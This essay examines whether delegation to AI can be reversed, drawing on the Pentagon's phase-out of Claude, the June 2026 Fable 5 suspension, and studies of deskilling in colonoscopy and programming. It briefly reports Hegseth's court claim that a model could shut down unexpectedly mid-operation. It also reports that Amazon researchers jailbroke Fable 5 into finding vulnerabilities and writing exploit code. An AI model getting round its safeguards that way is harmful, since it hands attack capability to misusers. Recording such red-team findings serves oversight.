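Some of the delay was unavoidable, because somebody had to rebuild the Maven workflows, test them and get the new models approved. But many of the people responsible for the change did not want it. They thought Claude was the best model available, and one IT contractor told Reuters that career IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". An official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it.

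A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. Such delays make the technical problem worse, since every workflow built on Claude in March also had to be replaced by August. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Officials and contractors were weighing whether to move fully to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

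Waiting was reasonable. If the dispute ended in July, an office that had rebuilt everything by June would have wasted its money and might have had to rebuild again. Outside the Pentagon, waiting largely worked, because Judge Lin struck down the wider ban on the day the six months expired. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that weekly users of Claude's government version had grown about eightfold since February, by Anthropic's own unverified count, and that a new discount agreement for government agencies followed on 27 October. Although Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, only the Pentagon's removal clearly lasted.

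The approval process is harder to classify. It is an obstacle to anyone inside the department, but the department sets many of the rules and can speed the process up, at the risk of letting a faulty model onto a secure network. The whole removal took much less time than Saunders's figure of 12 to 18 months. He may have been thinking of a completely new system rather than a new model on an already approved platform, or the department may have rushed.

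Companies with less built on Claude seem to have moved faster. Within days of the order, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, an investor said that ten of his firm's start-ups had backed off using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models for any part of its work. Neither example is conclusive, because the start-ups had not finished replacing Claude, and Lockheed relies on Pentagon contracts and so had good reason to sound positive about the order. These firms also had much more to lose by delaying, which could explain their speed as well as having less to replace does.

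No source estimates how much of the seven months was due to technical work and how much to reluctance. The technical work is enough to explain why the removal took months instead of days. It may also explain the missed deadline, depending on whose account of the summer is right.

### The official account and the BBC's sources

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, gave reporters his account on 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported it the next day. The BBC's account appeared on 5 October, and the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reprinted it in full as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The BBC spoke to former defence officials, contractors and others who knew how the Pentagon used AI, several of whom spoke anonymously.

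| | Michael, 10 September | The BBC's sources, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | About 90% of the move off Claude on classified systems complete; the rest due by the end of the month | Claude still in use the week before, for research, analysis and intelligence work |
| Maven | All moved "months ago" | Claude embedded in Maven and used through it |
| The replacements | The change has "been great"; Maven users like newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and find Grok faster | OpenAI's tools more widely adopted in some departments; early concern about moving away from Anthropic |

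Michael said in September that a tenth of the work still had to move, so both accounts point to some use of Claude late that month. They conflict over Maven. The BBC's sources described Claude as embedded there, and one said that Pentagon staff had used Anthropic's tools "throughout the whole period of the controversy". Kahn, who spoke on the record, took the October date as a sign that such systems are "not just plug and play". None of the BBC's sources explicitly said that Claude was still running inside Maven in the final week, although that is the natural reading of their account.

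Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right if Palantir had moved Maven's standard workflows to other models by the summer but left some users with access to Claude. No one has confirmed this. Otherwise one side is wrong, and neither is neutral. Michael had led the failed talks and had good reason to say that the consequences were mild. The BBC's sources included contractors who work on AI for the Pentagon and who may prefer the tool they already know. Michael also didn't say what his 90% figure measured, which could be users, programs or computing time.

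The two accounts imply different causes for the delay. If Maven had moved months before September, the hardest engineering was finished well before the deadline, and something else delayed the last tenth. If Claude was still in Maven in late September, the engineering may have taken seven months. The BBC said the reason for the delay was unclear.

Michael's praise for the new models is compatible with the complaints Reuters heard in March, since the suppliers had released newer models in between. But another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took him 20 minutes at home with Claude, which he paid for himself. He complained mainly that the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform didn't let him build agents or connect it to his email, so his account is weak evidence about which company's model is better. It does suggest that not everyone thought the department's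 AI had "been great".

### A phase-out is easier than a shutdown

The Pentagon kept Claude working while it built and approved the new models, so most of the work had already moved by the final day. The seven months therefore don't measure the Pentagon's restoration time, which starts at shutdown. If Trump had meant "immediately" literally, the department would have lost Claude on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, with no other large language model publicly known to be running on its classified networks. How long the work would then have suffered is unknown.

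The government evidently thought that suddenly losing a model would be serious. Hegseth argued in court that an AI model might shut down without warning and cause military operations to fail, and Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority calling this a "deeply sobering prospect". He was arguing against Anthropic's restrictions, but the military's dependence on AI would also have made it disruptive for the department itself to shut a model down immediately.

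A phase-out therefore lowers the withdrawal cost but leaves the suspect system running in the meantime. In the earlier example of a possible $1 billion harm, suppose that stopping at once would cost the owner $300 million and a seven-month phase-out would cost $50 million. The phase-out saves $250 million, so it is better only if the chance of the harm during those seven months is below 25%, or roughly 4% a month. An owner facing a higher monthly risk should pay the extra $250 million and stop the system now.

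The Pentagon could wait to remove Claude because it objected to the limits Anthropic placed on future uses, and it could keep using Claude within those limits until a replacement was ready. An owner who discovers that a model is leaking secrets or falsifying its results can't wait seven months to remove it. Anthropic also cooperated during the phase-out. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of a "smooth transition" and said it was a priority not to deprive troops of important tools during major combat operations. If Anthropic had gone bankrupt or walked away, the department would have had to manage without its supplier's help.

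### Why this was substitution

The case supports part of the off-switch reply. The Pentagon removed Claude within a year, even though Anthropic wanted to stay and many of the Pentagon's own staff agreed with Anthropic. Michael sensibly concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and the department now uses several.

But the work that Claude had been doing went to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which left the department at least as reliant on AI as before. The Pentagon was also encouraging people to use AI while it was removing Claude, the AI they knew best. One official told Vincent that he had given his team "an edict" that nobody could bring him work without running it through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn.

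The clearest report of work going back to people comes from an official who told Reuters in March that staff were, in some cases, using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets by hand, which Claude had previously done for them. He considered the whole shift wasteful. Excel was a fallback for a few tasks until another AI system arrived. His account shows that some staff could still do some of the work, but not how much slower they were or how many mistakes they made. It is also unclear whether anyone was still working this way by September.

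Nobody in authority proposed permanently returning Claude's work to people, although conditions for doing so were favourable. According to Anthropic's rehearing petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025. Other accounts put its arrival on classified government networks in 2024. On either date, staff had relied on it for less than two years when Trump gave his order, and many of those who had sorted and summarised the same kinds of information without it were presumably still employed.

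For some uses, it is surely right to object that there was nothing to reverse, because Claude only summarised information and people made the decisions. An analyst who reads the underlying reports and uses Claude to tidy her prose has delegated very little. But the BBC reported that officials frequently used the technology to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. If a senior officer reads only the brief, and nobody below him has read much more, the model has largely determined what he knows when he decides. How often that happened is not public, and we would first need to find out before calling the department's use of Claude delegation in the full sense.

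The dispute was also about authority, though of a different kind. The Pentagon said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Changing suppliers freed it from Anthropic's terms but not from all supplier terms, since OpenAI later amended its own agreement after seeking similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A better contract also does not help an official judge whether a model's summary left out the one report that mattered. That requires people who can do the job without the model, and a department with several interchangeable models on its networks has even less reason to keep paying those people.

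## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer in a single evening, even though it did not want to. The Pentagon, by comparison, took seven months to phase out Claude. Fable 5 was back within three weeks, and nobody has documented lasting damage to the organisations that used the two models. This episode is the best recent evidence that an off switch keeps delegation to AI reversible.

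### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic released both on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Their prompts made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Amazon told the Trump administration on Thursday night.

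Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone and left its other models running. IsDown (2026), a site that collects outage notices, lists Anthropic's suspension notice at 8:50 pm Eastern time, and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm. The government allowed selected US organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

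Many reports said that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, which NDTV counts from the directive. But in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said that officials phoned at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe. That deadline would have expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the directive arrived, so the 90 minutes seem to belong to an earlier demand, which Anthropic did not meet. The shutdown took four to five hours from the directive.

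The model that returned was more restricted. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests, which go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that two government bodies had rejected the company's first fixes.

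Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after a short period would have to pay for it by use. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that Anthropic had always planned to start charging by use after 22 June, although some saw these terms as a trade-off for the model's return.

### Why everyone lost access

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An email address and a credit card don't reveal a customer's citizenship, and a business customer may pass on requests from thousands of people whom Anthropic never deals with. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* adds that the letter threatened criminal and civil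 penalties, so blocking everyone was the safe way to comply.

The government may have wanted that result. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The official was anonymous and spoke for one side of the dispute, but the account fits the administration's attempts earlier that day to have the models pulled. If it is right, the government wanted more than the order formally required. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that export law covers the use of a model over the internet, because the user receives the model's answers and never the model itself.

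Two weeks later the government used a more selective method. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of organisations at over 100. Anthropic could check a list of organisations far more easily than the citizenship of every user. A supplier that already knows who its users are can withdraw a system from only some of them.

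### What customers lost and what they used instead

Notion, which makes workplace software, had let customers build automated agents on Fable 5, and it moved those agents to Opus 4.8 when the model became unavailable. Pulsetic's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Notion's status notice, rates the incident "minor" and gives its length as 18 days and 19 hours. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) reproduces a notice that requests to Fable 5 through Netlify, a web-hosting company, were failing. That notice doesn't mention an automatic replacement.

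Opus 4.8 was not completely reliable as a fallback. IsDown lists raised error rates on it just over an hour after the suspension notice, and The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports errors across several Claude models on 23 June. Users moving from Fable 5 may have added to the load, but Anthropic's models had similar errors on most days of the previous week, so these may have been ordinary faults.

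The most serious claim of harm came from Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software developers include Canadians working from Canada. Legion sued the US government on 23 June. In its complaint, quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), it called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that it could never recover the ground it lost during the suspension. Yet Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the suspension, so Legion must have been building its product with something else until its release. Legion also had a reason to call the harm irreparable, because it planned to seek an injunction, and courts usually grant one only to a plaintiff facing irreparable harm.

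Legion's rivals lost Fable 5 on the same evening, which further weakens its argument about competition. The argument is stronger when some firms get access before others, as happened with Mythos 5 on 26 June.

Executives in India told NDTV about an "operational shock" and disrupted business processes. None of the five executives NDTV quoted gave a figure for lost hours or money, or named a process that had stopped.

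### What the available figures measure

Nobody appears to have measured the work that customers left undone. The only evidence of their losses is statements from executives, analysts and Legion. The existing figures cover Anthropic's traffic and sales.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that developers use to send requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's share of the traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last full week of June, while GLM, a Chinese family of models, rose from zero to 6.7%. The analysis attributes most of Anthropic's loss to the suspension, but a new GLM model came out four days after the directive at about a tenth of Fable 5's price and would probably have drawn some customers anyway. The analysis also gets several dates wrong, including the day access returned.

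The same data suggest that the suspension disrupted little. In the week before Fable 5 was released, Anthropic's models handled about 4.6 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) through OpenRouter. In the last full week of June, with Fable 5 switched off, Anthropic's older models handled 5.6 trillion.

Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the government's decision, and then recovered. Annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. Hammond also cites data from the payments group Ramp on spending by 70,000 companies. More than two months after its release, Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of what they spent on Anthropic's tools. Analysts blamed its price and said that older models could do most of what businesses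 needed. In July, with Fable 5 back on sale, Opus 4.8 led with 28%, according to Ramp figures on the blog of Simon Willison, a software developer.

### Why stopping cost so little

When Fable 5 was suspended, it was new, and Anthropic's older models were still running. According to the research firm Forrester, cited in *Quantitative Analysis*, companies had not had time to integrate Fable 5 deeply. Their old settings still worked, their staff remembered them, and Opus 4.8 could take over that evening.

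If the older model, Opus 4.8, could do 95% of a customer's work as well as Fable 5 did, then losing Fable 5 for nineteen days disrupted about as much of that work as losing all AI for one day would have.

The government acted on a suspicion that may have been mistaken. Anthropic says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. If they are right, the government withdrew a leading model on weak grounds, and its users went nineteen days without it and suffered no obvious harm. A defender of the off switch can reasonably cite this as evidence.

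But hardly any of this work seems to have gone back to people. Notion's agents kept running on a substitute, an older model from the same supplier. The suspension therefore provides little evidence of how those customers would have managed without AI.

### The same order after three years of use

In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, Lee imagines a bank's AI assistant stopping while it is checking a customer's suspicious transaction. If the bank had relied on that model for three years, and the supplier had since retired all its older models, the long use and the lack of an older model would each make withdrawing the model more disruptive, in different ways.

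| Time in use | An older model still runs | No older model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three days | The bank restores last week's settings | The bank returns to last week's methods, with the same staff |
| Three years | The older model must do work designed around the newer one | The bank must adapt another supplier's model or find people who can do the work |

After three years, a fallback model may not be ready to take over, even if it is still available. The bank will have given the newer model tasks that the older one does badly, and may have dropped the checks that the older one needed. It may also need permission to switch models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find out, before moving work to another model, whether customer commitments, validation procedures or industry regulations require a fresh review.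 In June 2026 many customers could return to a model they had used the previous week, so they probably had little to review.

Without an older model, the bank would face a rebuild like the Pentagon's, but with nothing running in the meantime. Customers who had Opus 4.8 could wait for the suspension to end, but the bank, like the Pentagon's offices, would have to guess whether rebuilding was worth the money, because the June directive set no end date.

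The defender can answer that older models stay available as long as customers pay for them, and the Ramp figures suggest that many do. A bank could also keep a second supplier ready. That would help against an order aimed at one company, but perhaps less against one aimed at a level of capability. An administration official told Axios that any model at least as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Under such an order, the bank might have only weaker models to choose from, after three years of building on a stronger one.

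### Who held the switch

The condition for switching off assumed that the owner weighs the danger against what she would lose by switching off. In June, the government judged the danger, Anthropic disabled the models, and the customers who had delegated work to them bore much of the disruption. The government was not obliged to consider what those customers would lose. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the government's order and did not need to.

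There is still a good argument for letting someone other than the user or supplier hold a switch, because those two may bear little of the harm. Amodei accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, but he objected to how the government used its power in June. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, similarly calls the order a "standardless export letter". In July, two members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

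An AI system's owner can switch it off, but most customers only rent the system. They can stop using it whenever they like but can't keep it running when someone else wants it stopped. Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, told NDTV that businesses had learned that "a single foreign government's decision had become their outage". Their position was closer to that of the hunters whom Amherst denied gunpowder than to Amherst's.

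Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, but that claim did not keep the model available. Legion went to court eleven days after the directive, and the model returned eight days later because Anthropic and the government had reached an agreement. Customers on the list for Mythos 5 had no firmer guarantee of access, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" in the letter that restored their access.

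## Colonoscopy in Poland: how doctors performed without the AI

Most customers who lost Fable 5 moved their work to another model, so nobody found out how well their staff could have done it alone. Better evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that began using an AI on some days in late 2021 to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. Over the next three months, on days without the AI, doctors found these growths in a noticeably smaller share of patients than before the centres introduced it.

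### The fall from 28% to 22%

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and removing them early helps prevent it. The standard measure of how well doctors search is the *adenoma detection rate*, the proportion of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen and the doctor decides what to do about them, so the doctors had delegated only part of the search.

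Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at these centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years' experience. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the equipment switched the AI on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. The researchers went back through records from September 2021 to March 2022 and compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with unaided examinations from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it.

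| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, meaning doctors detected an adenoma in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be slight or more than a third of the original rate.

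Detection of the most dangerous growths did not fall. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and they found cancer in six patients before the AI was introduced and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they don't indicate any.

### Objections to the Polish study

The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, weeks after the centres started using the AI, and they used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and hurried doctors might miss more.

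However, the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and some of these must have replaced screening examinations. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less than the number of diagnostic examinations did. There is also a little evidence from Montreal that tiredness does not matter much. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* reports an unaided detection rate of 39.4% in a doctor's first three examinations of the day and 40.9% in later ones.

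The change in patients is harder to rule out as an explanation, because people from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the later group. They could not adjust for everything, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

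The fall was also much larger among the women. The rate for the five women in the group dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The five women thus account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall, and nobody has a good explanation for this. Budzyń and colleagues warn against reading much into results for small groups of doctors.

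The researchers also considered whether the doctors' skills might have changed for reasons unrelated to AI, and argued that experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. That is reasonable, but it makes their own finding more surprising. These doctors had decades of practice and still worked without AI in almost half of the later examinations, so they probably had not forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

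A loss of attention seems more likely than a loss of ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to an AI's prompts become less motivated and less focused when they work without them, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. A doctor who has stopped searching the edges of the screen may still recognise every adenoma she looks at. If so, the restoration time could be short. The records do not show how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped settle the question.

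In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation". They argued that doctors with a reliable AI might spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Three of the Polish study's researchers replied to this and other letters, describing their work as "hypothesis-generating" and saying the field now needed good trials to find out whether the effect was real.

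### Whether unaided performance recovers

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports one such trial, which followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because the Norwegian registry already recorded this.

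| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This interval excludes a fall as large as the 31% estimated in Poland, although the Polish estimate is uncertain and the two studies counted different types of growth.

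Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore fade once the AI is removed, which would make delegation easier to reverse.

But the Norwegian doctors may never have lost any skill. The experienced ones found no more polyps with AI than without it, and some disliked its sound signal, so they may have largely ignored it and never come to depend on it. The results are also averaged over a phase that lasted months, so poor performance in the first two weeks would barely affect them. Nobody has yet measured the same doctors getting worse and then recovering, so we don't know how long this skill takes to return.

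A three-year study in Japan by Okumura and colleagues is also reassuring. According to Pedersen and colleagues, unaided detection did not decline after the AI arrived, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a modest loss of skill.

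The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill by using AI is therefore weak. The Polish result is worrying, but it has several possible explanations, and the later studies don't confirm it. A short restoration time is plausible here, at least for doctors who already know the work and still do some of it without AI.

### The enrichment paradox model

Some researchers expect much worse. In March 2026 three engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea published a mathematical model in which people can lose a skill to AI almost permanently. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use *H* for human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and *D* for the share of tasks that people delegate. Capability changes over time according to this equation:

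*dH/dt* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first part is learning. It contains (1 − *D*) because people learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, (*H* + ε) because they learn faster if they already know something, and (1 − *H*) because they learn more slowly as they approach full competence. The constant α sets the speed of learning, and ε is a small number that represents what people could still pick up from scratch through teaching. The second part is forgetting, which has a speed set by β and grows with the share of work delegated.

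A second equation describes how delegation spreads. People delegate more when the AI's capability, *K*, is higher than their own, and more still when others around them delegate. This creates a feedback loop, because people who delegate practise less, so their own capability falls, the AI looks better by comparison, and they delegate more. The model's name comes from ecology, where giving a prey species more food can destabilise the predator-prey system.

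The model has two stable end states, one where people keep full capability and delegate nothing, and one where they delegate everything and can do nothing themselves. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different values of *K*. When the AI had less than 80% of full human competence, average human capability stayed above 0.8. At 85% it was 0.59, at 90% it was 0.16, and at 95% it was 0.045. They call the point of steepest decline *K\** and put it at about 0.85.

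The threshold comes from the simulation, which adds random variation to each person's skill and habits. In the equations alone, the state of full capability stays stable until the AI matches people completely, at *K* = 1, but this variation can push people into the feedback loop at a lower *K*.

To see why recovery is slow when little skill remains, suppose that the owner switches the AI off and people do all the work again. Then *D* is 0, forgetting stops, and only α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*) is left. With the paper's baseline values, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, a person with no skill at all starts learning at 0.05 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.0005 per unit of time, or a twentieth of a percentage point. Somebody who has kept a quarter of full capability learns about twenty times faster from the first day. Solving the equation gives the time each would need to get back to half of full capability:

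| Capability at shutdown | Gain in the first unit of time | Time to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 1 point | 21 |
| 0.10 | about 0.5 points | 42 |
| 0.01 | about 0.1 points | 78 |
| 0 | about 0.05 points | 92 |

It takes the complete beginner over half of the 92 units to get from 0 to 0.1. After that, learning speeds up because there is some skill to build on. The baseline values have no fixed unit, but if one unit were a week, the complete beginner would need about 21 months and the person with a quarter of the skill about five months.

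These are long delays, but they are much shorter than Park and colleagues suggest. Their supplement gives about 2,000 units for the climb from 0 to 0.5, and the paper says that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. The 2,000 seems to be 1 divided by αε, the time needed to reach full capability if learning stayed at its first-day rate, but in their equation learning accelerates. Elsewhere in the paper they give a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε, which agrees with the table if people start with 1% of full capability.

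The paper describes recovery as orders of magnitude slower than the original loss, but recovery is faster in its own model. At the baseline forgetting rate of 0.03, people who delegate everything take about 130 time units to fall from a skill level of 0.5 to 0.01, and 78 to recover. People in the model stay helpless because they keep delegating to an AI that is always better than they are. A defender of the off switch could fairly cite this result, provided that somebody uses the switch and can survive the wait for skills to return.

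Only some of the model rests on data. Park and colleagues calculated forgetting rates from four studies: students using GPT-4, people navigating by GPS, airline pilots on autopilot, and the Polish doctors. Each rate comes from a single measured decline, so the curve was bound to fit. For the doctors, they treated the whole fall in detection as lost capability and spread it over 12 weeks of "continuous" AI use, although the AI was off for nearly half of the examinations counted. They also fitted the equation to school maths scores from 15 countries, using internet access as a proxy for delegation. The fit was good, but many other things changed in those schools, and they do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

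The speed of relearning is an assumption for doctors and pilots, because none of the four studies measured it. The shape of the learning term, which produces both the threshold and the slow start, is also an assumption. Park and colleagues say that *K\** is a "model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact", and that longitudinal studies should test for it. By their rough measure, which divides an AI's exam scores by those of human experts, GPT-4 was already at 0.86 in March 2023. If the threshold is real, office work has been past it for more than three years, so such a test should be possible.

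### Programmers who learned with AI

The Polish doctors could at worst have lost a skill they already had, but people who learn a job with AI beside them may never acquire the skill, and most figures on AI use would not show this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use at work show how people use their existing abilities much more readily than whether newcomers are developing any. It does not claim that AI has already damaged learning on a large scale.

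The best experiment so far comes from two researchers at Anthropic. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software developers complete coding tasks with Trio, a programming library that was new to them, and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. According to Anthropic's own account, those with AI learned less, averaging 50% on a quiz afterwards compared with 67% for those without it, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.01). They also saved hardly any time, finishing the tasks in about 23 minutes compared with about 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

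The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code does not work. This makes sense because, according to The Decoder, the developers without AI ran into more errors along the way. Fixing them was annoying and probably taught them a good deal. Debugging is also the skill a company most needs from its staff when the AI that wrote its code becomes unavailable.

How people used the AI seems to matter. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that developers who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose their own approach, and those who were struggling or in a hurry may have been more likely to hand over the coding. The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups does not have this problem. Its main weakness is that half an hour with one library is weak evidence of how somebody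 develops over five years in a job.

Other studies suggest the same, but their results depend more on what people chose to do. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked for help more often when it was cheap, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in practice were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those on the rosters of two elite programming contests. The paper's explanation is that contestants have to qualify without AI, so only people who used it to support their practice, rather than replace it, got through.

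An out-of-practice expert and a person who never learned may perform equally badly on the day after a shutdown, but the expert should recover much sooner. Park and colleagues represent this difference with ε, which they set at 0.25 for an individual who retains traces of an old skill and 0.01 for an institution that has lost it. Recovery takes 28 units of time in the first case and 78 in the second. Beginners also need teachers. If a hospital's only good teachers are doctors with nearly 30 years of experience, it has perhaps a decade to have them train others, and less if it stops recruiting trainees.

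No colonoscopy study has tested doctors who trained with AI from the start. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 examinations before the trial began. In another letter on the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, of Sheba Medical Center in Israel, worried that trainees who wait for the AI's markings might never develop the search habits of a good endoscopist. This is still a guess, though a reasonable one given the results of the programming experiment.

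### Developers who did not want to work without AI

People may also be able to work without AI but refuse to. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, discovered this by accident while studying how much AI speeds up experienced software developers. In early 2025, it paid developers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR encountered the refusals in a second round, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools.

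More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Another said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could do in two hours but would take him 20. A third compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

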